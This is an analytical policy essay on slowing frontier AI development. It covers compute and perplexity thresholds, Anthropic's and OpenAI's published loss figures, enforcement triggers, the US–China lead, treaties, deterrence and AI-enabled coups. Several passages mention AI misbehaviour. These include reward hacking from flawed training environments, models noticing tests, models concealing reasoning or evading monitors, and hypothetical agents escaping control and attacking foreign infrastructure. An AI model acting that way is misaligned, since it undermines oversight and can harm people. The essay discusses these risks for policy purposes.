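Parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software corrects it. (Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those.)

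Suppose a developer is planning a model with 100 billion parameters. If it trains on 16 trillion tokens, the total is:

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.6 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁴

With 17 trillion tokens, it is:

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁵

The larger run crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the smaller one doesn't, although users would struggle to tell the two models apart. The smaller model would also cross the threshold if the developer used another 5% of compute on reinforcement learning, so a law has to state whether later training counts. California's SB 53 counts it.

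The bigger problem is that compute has become a worse guide to a model's ability. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI attributed this to OpenAI's finding that it could gain more from later training. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold set by both California and New York, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*.

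The strongest Claude models may still be covered by those laws. A commenter on backslashN's Shortform (2026), a discussion of the disclosure, pointed out that it says only "most", so Mythos and Fable could have used more. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without crossing 10²⁶ in one run, even with no limit on its research speed.

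Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its rivals train less efficiently and so are more likely to be above the higher threshold already. Lowering the threshold helps for a while, but if the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the new threshold soon after.

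### Abilities, automation and size

A capability trigger is closer to the harm legislators care about. If the worry is biological weapons, an official can test whether a model helps a novice make one. The drawbacks are that somebody has to build the model first and that good tests become less useful as models improve. METR's latest review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A lab that wants to stay below a threshold can also give the model poor tools or too little time during testing. The law should therefore let outside examiners run the tests, starting before training ends.

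The natural trigger for stricter rules on recursive self-improvement is the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. AI's share of the research is the hardest of these to measure because, as with Amodei's forecast about code, an AI could write nearly every line while people still made the important decisions.

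The speed of progress is no easier to measure. Anthropic set its own threshold at a doubling of its earlier pace, and METR's estimates fell on either side of it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. A legal trigger at that threshold would have led to a lawsuit before it improved safety. A lower trigger, or one that takes effect when an evaluator finds it *plausible* that the pace has doubled, would at least settle what to do when the evidence is this unclear.

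Revenue and spending are easier to audit, but they reveal little about a model. They are useful for deciding which companies must let examiners in. They shouldn't decide when restrictions begin or end, because a dangerous model remains dangerous when its developer's revenue falls. A revenue test alone would also miss a lab that is funded by investors and has no customers. Anthropic's framework would cover that lab through its spending on AI research, if the law defines research well.

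Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write such a definition for a compute cap in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but theirs excludes some safety work and product development. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities research, because wrongly excluding an activity damages the rule more than wrongly including one. They also ignore activities that use little computing power. That suits a compute cap, but a spending test written the same way could miss an expensive team of researchers with few chips.

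### OpenAI's yardstick

OpenAI has proposed another way to measure the model. On November 22, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published scores for OpenAI's models on a measure called perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that every developer should use it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he wants labs to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

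Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain it. Give the model "I" and record the probability it assigned to "really", then do the same for each later word. Suppose the three probabilities are 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Take the negative natural logarithm of each and average them:

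(2.08 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.39

This average is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, which here is 4. The model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model would have a lower loss and perplexity. For example, it might give probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

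On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built a broader proposal on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that wanting to keep people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". The proposal does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance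 or set a penalty.

Downes is right about the proposal as it stands, because it sets no number for the limit and so wouldn't restrain anyone. Adding a number wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI wants to limit AI relative to people, and a perplexity score can't show how far a model exceeds people at the things that matter. In 2022, Redwood Research found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even quite small language models. Someone would also have to work out which scores correspond to which abilities, and keep checking that the relationship held.

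Still, perplexity has advantages. It measures a broad range of abilities with one number, it is still informative when many benchmarks no longer are, and a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Publishing the scores also put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since competitors can now see how much progress it has made.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper published the losses of Anthropic's own models and called the measure an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons not to rely on it as a limit. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores below come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

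| Developer | Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
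| Anthropic | Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Losses depend on the text a lab uses and on how it splits that text into tokens, as Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Only losses from the same company should therefore be compared, and Anthropic's lower losses don't mean its models are better.

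Kaplan's most convincing objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic might have commercial reasons to dislike a limit on pretraining, but the strongest examples against one are OpenAI's models.

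In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models, he estimated that capability scores rise by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points for the open-weight frontier. If this held for the frontier labs, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75% of the current pace. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly, because labs under a cap would put more effort into everything it didn't restrict. But even a rule that made one year's progress take two years would delay progress far more than the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants.

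The next objection to using loss is that labs could easily manipulate it. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so a developer could change the last stage of pretraining to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. By contrast, a lab could lower its score on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying to its auditors.

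Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would lead labs to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Kaplan adds that in an automated audit of four recent Claude models, misaligned behavior fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

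Four models from one company are weak evidence, and as Kaplan acknowledges, Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a model with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too, which is reassuring only if people can trust those models.

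Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) agrees in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that automation and monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. Using several measures makes the rules harder to game, but it also gives a lab more to argue about when the measures disagree. The law would therefore have to specify that crossing the threshold on any one measure is enough to trigger the stricter rules.

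A drop in loss would be a sensible trigger for testing. If a lab's new model had a loss well below that of its last one, the lab would have to call in examiners, and whether stricter rules followed would depend on their findings. This compares each lab only with itself, so differences between labs' methods wouldn't matter.

Anthropic's figures also show why a trigger has to cover unreleased models. By September, Anthropic had a model that outscored Fable 5.2, and it still had not released that model when Kaplan published the figures in December. A rule that counted only released models would have missed it for more than two months.

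### The trouble with "precursors"

The trigger in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is its list of "precursor" traits, which has to catch dangerous new systems without outlawing existing products. Simple wordings of the traits that people worry about, which are illustrations and not the bill's text, show how hard that is:

| A drafter might write | What is already in use that it could cover |
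|---|---|
| "Outperforms human experts" | Chess programs; AlphaFold |
| "Can improve AI systems" | Coding assistants; software that tunes a model's settings |
| "Can act without human supervision" | Customer service agents; automated trading |
| "Can conceal its reasoning from people" | Claude Mythos 5.1, which is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked |
| "Can gain unauthorized access to computers" | Security firms' hacking tools; most frontier models |

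Adding conditions to the trigger helps. The wording "can carry out every stage of developing a frontier model, with no human decisions" would exclude coding assistants and chess programs, but a lab could escape it by paying someone to click "approve" once a day. The drafter could change the wording to "no meaningful human decisions", but people would then argue about which decisions are meaningful.

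Westover and Sheffield's preference for counting too much works for a compute cap because a lab only loses some computing time if there is a mistake, but it is much riskier for a ban. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and a developer that can't tell whether its product is legal may withdraw it. I think precursor traits would work better as triggers for inspection than as crimes, because a chess company inspected by mistake would only lose an afternoon.

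An inspector could enforce Representative Casar's narrower ban on recursive self-improvement by checking logs to see whether agents are choosing and running experiments without people. The inspector wouldn't have to guess what a model might be able to do.

### Who decides that the line has been crossed?

A company is the first to know that it has met the trigger, but it also has the most to lose by admitting it. The public waited from August to November to learn that METR doubted Anthropic's estimate of its own research speed. If a three-month delay is normal, a 90-day waiting period could end before anyone agreed that it should have started.

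The EU's compute trigger is well designed. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The stricter rules then apply unless the developer persuades the Commission that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk without waiting for the developer to notify it, including after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

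Capability and automation triggers need more judgment, so someone with access to the evidence and no stake in the result should make the first decision. An embedded evaluator could report that a trigger had plausibly been met, and temporary limits would start that day. A regulator would then have a few weeks to confirm or lift them, and the company could go to court. That would give evaluators a lot of power, and a mistaken report could delay a lab's work by weeks. But the limits would expire unless the regulator confirmed them, whereas a lab that had already used a dangerous model to train its successor could not easily undo that.

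Expert panels can help with disputes if the government appoints the members beforehand and tells them what to look for. Microsoft and OpenAI left their experts to decide whether something was AGI. A public panel should get a deadline and a narrower question, such as whether a model completed a named set of research tasks without help.

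## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

American triggers and caps would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Opponents of slowing down therefore warn that the US would give away its lead. By their argument, China would overtake the US if the delay were longer than that lead. If the US led by seven months and lost five, it would still be two months ahead, provided that China carried on as before.

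Amodei, Sacks and Huang all worry about losing to China, but they want different policies. Amodei would use part of the lead for safety work. In his September essay, he wrote that coordinated pacing could give labs time for this work without sacrificing the American lead. He put cooperation with authoritarian governments last among his three steps and warned that their compliance would be hard to verify. His company, Anthropic, also wants a longer lead. Its *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

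Sacks wouldn't give up any of the lead. He was one of three officials who signed the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, and he has argued that heavy regulation at home would help China catch up. Huang told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then softened this to say China was "nanoseconds behind" the US. Like Sacks, he wants lighter regulation, but he also wants to sell China more American chips so that its developers keep building on American technology. His company, Nvidia, would earn billions of dollars from those sales.

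### How big is the lead?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, whose data run to December 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Estimates from 2026 are similar. The AI Futures Project put the gap at four to eight months in August. In November, Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy and technology, put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parekh's newsletter that month described the lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months.

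These figures depend on which tests people use. In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But developers can train for public tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but that comparison isn't strictly between China and the US. Published scores also leave out unreleased models, and by November Anthropic had one well ahead of anything it sold. The true lead may therefore be somewhat longer than seven months.

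The lead is much larger when measured in computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine to one. Wang puts it at about seven to one. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia.

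Satellite images support this picture. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated which chips would fill them. The site is one of China's largest AI data centers, but Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

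### Why the two measures differ

A nine-to-one advantage in chips sounds worth more than seven months. But labs have been increasing the computing power they use so quickly that even a large multiple represents a fairly short time. Suppose a leading lab uses four times as much each year. A country with nine times its rival's computing power would then be ahead by:

ln 9 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.58 years, or 19 months

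Companies train models, though, and each has only part of its country's chips. Parrack estimates that one leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. The same formula gives:

ln 3.5 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.90 years, or 11 months

Good engineering, copying and easy public benchmarks could account for the remaining difference between 11 months and the seven that Epoch AI measured.

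China could narrow the gap by pooling its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If the US has 75% of the total and China has a fifth as much, the ratio that analysis uses, a single Chinese national project could have 15%, the same as Google. At Parrack's ratio it would have about 8%, still enough to rival OpenAI. Beijing would have to take chips away from its own companies and get different types of machines at many sites to work together. Even so, the US lead in total chips is less secure than it looks if only China pools its chips.

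Computing power should matter more as AI does more of the research. Parrack calculates that a lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a rival might do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. It could then give up almost half its speed and still keep pace with the rival. The US could also run many more copies of its models than China in factories, offices and the military. This is a good reason to think China would not gain the upper hand just by matching America's best model. But these advantages would matter little if the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive weapon or escaped everyone's control.

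### How much delay could the lead cover?

The proposals to slow American labs would use up very different amounts of the lead. The table below takes three possible leads and subtracts the delays that Lifland and his colleagues estimated. It assumes that China doesn't slow down.

| Proposal | Delay | If the lead is 4 months | If it is 7 months | If it is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 1 month | 3 ahead | 6 ahead | 11 ahead |
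| 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | Between 0.5 ahead and 1 behind | 2 to 3.5 ahead | 7 to 8.5 ahead |
| SB 27, on an optimistic view | About 12 months | 8 behind | 5 behind | Level |
| The year or two Amodei wants | 12 to 24 months | 8 to 20 behind | 5 to 17 behind | Between level and 12 behind |

The objection about China is therefore weak against the waiting period Amodei proposed for Congress, because a typical lead is longer than that. It is much stronger against a delay of a year or more. People who think safety research needs that long have to show either that the lead will grow or that China will slow down too.

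If the US slowed down, its lead would shrink gradually. A seven-month lead would last 14 months if the US halved its pace and China kept its own. The AI Futures Project argues that the US could watch China's progress and speed up again if China came close. That would require good intelligence about unreleased Chinese models and a government willing to lift its restrictions in time, but not in response to rumors.

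### Would China slow down as well?

Chinese developers learn from American models, so slower American progress might slow them too. One method is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the US stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up, rather than four to eight months, because it would have no newer American models or methods to copy.

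The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that the steady gap is evidence of copying, because Chinese companies innovating independently would be unlikely to stay a few months behind so consistently. But the gap would also stay constant if both countries increased their computing power at the same rate. The difference in spending is better evidence. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies that stay close while spending so much less must be relying on something besides chips, whether that is talent, efficiency or copying.

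If China's progress fell to three-quarters of its current speed while American labs ran at half speed, a seven-month lead would last 28 months instead of 14. Whether China slows that much depends on how the American slowdown works. Because California's SB 27 would allow sales during the waiting period, a Chinese company could start distilling a new model immediately. An R&D compute cap would encourage labs to serve more customers, which could give Chinese companies more answers to train on. Either law would slow China mainly by delaying the *next* American model, and would work better if labs could detect and block large-scale copying.

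Theft would be worse than distillation, since a country that stole a model's weights could catch up immediately. Parrack points out that frontier labs are not on track to protect themselves against a determined foreign government. If an American lab raced ahead without fixing this, China might steal the model it built. Slowing down gives a lab time to improve its security, but the law would have to make sure the lab did so.

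### Buying time with chip controls

The US can also lengthen its lead by making it harder for China to get chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect single training runs less than the wider industry, because China can probably gather enough chips for one impressive model. It is much harder for China to run thousands of experiments at once while also serving hundreds of millions of customers.

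The controls have had large loopholes. Chinese companies have smuggled Nvidia chips into the country and rented others in data centers abroad. The Russian site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that China's rented foreign computing power was equivalent to about a million H100s and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei's total sales of its main AI chip, the 910C, came to only about 690,000 by March 2026. According to Parekh's newsletter, Washington and the American labs moved in November to block smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation together. If these measures work, the gap between the United States and China should widen during 2027.

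Huang objects that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. Somala and Bye think Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch Nvidia, because the controls also restrict the equipment for making chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports that China expects its own chip effort to take about ten years. Huang's objection therefore matters mainly if AGI is further away than that. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes the belief that the US can lock in a permanent advantage.

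The controls could also make an agreement harder to reach. Anthropic thinks China will be readier to talk about safety if the US is far ahead, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also treats a longer lead as bargaining power. But the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the American approach could provoke conflict and wreck progress toward shared safety rules. A Chinese official who read Anthropic's paper would learn that the US meant to stay one or two years ahead, and might reasonably ask what China would gain by agreeing to stop where it was. The US could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but it would then give up part of the lead that would let it slow down without falling behind.

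### Three ways to restrain both countries

An agreement with China could give the US far more time to slow down than any national lead. Hal Brands argues in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) that an American slowdown has to come with serious efforts to get China to show restraint. In early 2025, after DeepSeek had matched recent American models, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib thought China's progress made collaboration more rational for the US than a race.

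Three proposals describe in some detail how two countries that distrust each other might do this. The first is "Plan A", from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. The second is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. The third is deterrence, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI.

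| | Plan A | Draft treaty | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | How fast both countries advance | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | A bid by one country for AI dominance |
| Who checks | Auditors inside the labs, with monitoring devices in data centers | International inspectors and each country's spies | Each country's spies |
| What they check | What the chips are doing, and research that everyone must publish | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Signs that a rival is close to a breakthrough |
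| What happens to a violator | It risks losing its chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Sabotage, from cyberattacks up to strikes on data centers |
| Time to set up | Longest, because some of the equipment doesn't exist yet | Months of inspections after however long the talks take | Little, since both countries already spy on each other |

Under Plan A, both countries would keep using AI while slowing its development. Engineers would modify many of their chips so they could run existing models but not train new ones. Unused computing power would pile up, however, and if the deal collapsed, either country could suddenly use all of it to race ahead. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which, as in nuclear deterrence, each country would be deterred by the threat of retaliation. A country that broke the deal would expect to lose its chips.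 The group thinks such an agreement could last for years, potentially decades. If the two governments had to start tomorrow, without monitoring equipment, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while.

The draft treaty is stricter and simpler. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 20 times that much in 2023 and DeepSeek's R1 about four times. Countries would gather their chips into registered sites, and inspectors would ignore groups smaller than about 16 H100s. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s would need roughly five years to reach the limit, so this exemption is fairly safe today. It becomes less safe as training methods improve, so the treaty also restricts research into them. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would work if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

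Satellites can help inspectors find data centers but can't replace the inspectors. Cottier and Bye's estimate for the Huawei site ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and a photograph of a roof can't show whether the chips below are training a model or running one for customers.

Arms control treaties have taken anything from weeks to years to negotiate. In 1963 the US, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground after less than a month of final talks, partly because each could detect violations from its own territory. Earlier talks on a complete ban had failed for years, largely over inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let each side send inspectors to the other's bases, came six years after negotiations began. A limit on AI training needs inspectors too, so the missile treaty is the better guide. Talks that started now and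 took six years would finish at the end of 2032, long after the companies' leaders expect AGI.

The US and China could try to deter each other without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any project to build a superintelligence that endangered their survival. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks and others, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argues that it already describes the superpowers' position. But nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Spies would have to recognize the right moment, and even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic, struggled to tell whether research had doubled in speed. A government that acted too early could start a war over a harmless training run. The threat would also encourage both countries to hide their work underground or spread it over many sites. The paper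 recommends clear warnings and agreed inspections to reduce these dangers, but those would require many of the same arrangements as a treaty.

### A single government project

The opposite answer to Chinese competition is for the US government to build AGI itself. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that every month of lead matters for safety because two countries in a close race would both abandon caution.

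A national project would have safety advantages. American labs would stop racing one another, so the project's managers could delay a dangerous model without losing customers. The government could guard the model's weights as it guards nuclear secrets. Pooling the country's chips would also prevent China from catching up just by pooling its own, and would give the project a longer lead in which to work on alignment.

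But managers who could slow down might not choose to. Hegseth has already told the Pentagon that moving too slowly is a bigger danger than imperfect alignment. A secret project would also have fewer outsiders to notice a problem and no rival lab to show that a safer method worked. China might see the project as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors say a rival would sabotage such a bid, and they warn against a Manhattan Project for this reason.

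The gravest danger is that a president or a few officials could use the project's AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that people who want to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace them. A leader with sole control of the best models might not need anyone's consent. Possible protections include training models to refuse illegal orders, giving Congress and the courts access to equally capable AI, and having independent auditors check models for hidden loyalties. These would have to be in place before the project succeeded. The government's dispute with Anthropic began when the government refused to rule out mass surveillance of Americans, which suggests that officials would resist at least some of these protections. A project run by several democracies would be harder for one leader to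 misuse, but slower to set up.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

The U.S. and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, September 14, 2026) urged them to discuss slowing AI development at their next meeting. Six days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a more modest step, a system for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls were not part of the talks.

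Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On September 25, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the subject "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Neither government accepted any limit on its own AI development. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

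The channel could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington explained quickly. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite American accusations that China steals AI technology. But a warning also reveals that a lab has lost control of something, and perhaps how capable its models are, so each government will be tempted to wait until it is sure.

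It is also unclear what either side has to report. As of mid-November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in fell below California's reporting threshold and might fall below the channel's too. The governments could make the threshold clearer by listing a few events that always require a call, such as an AI agent entering computers in the other country.

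They also need to make sure somebody answers when the other side calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.
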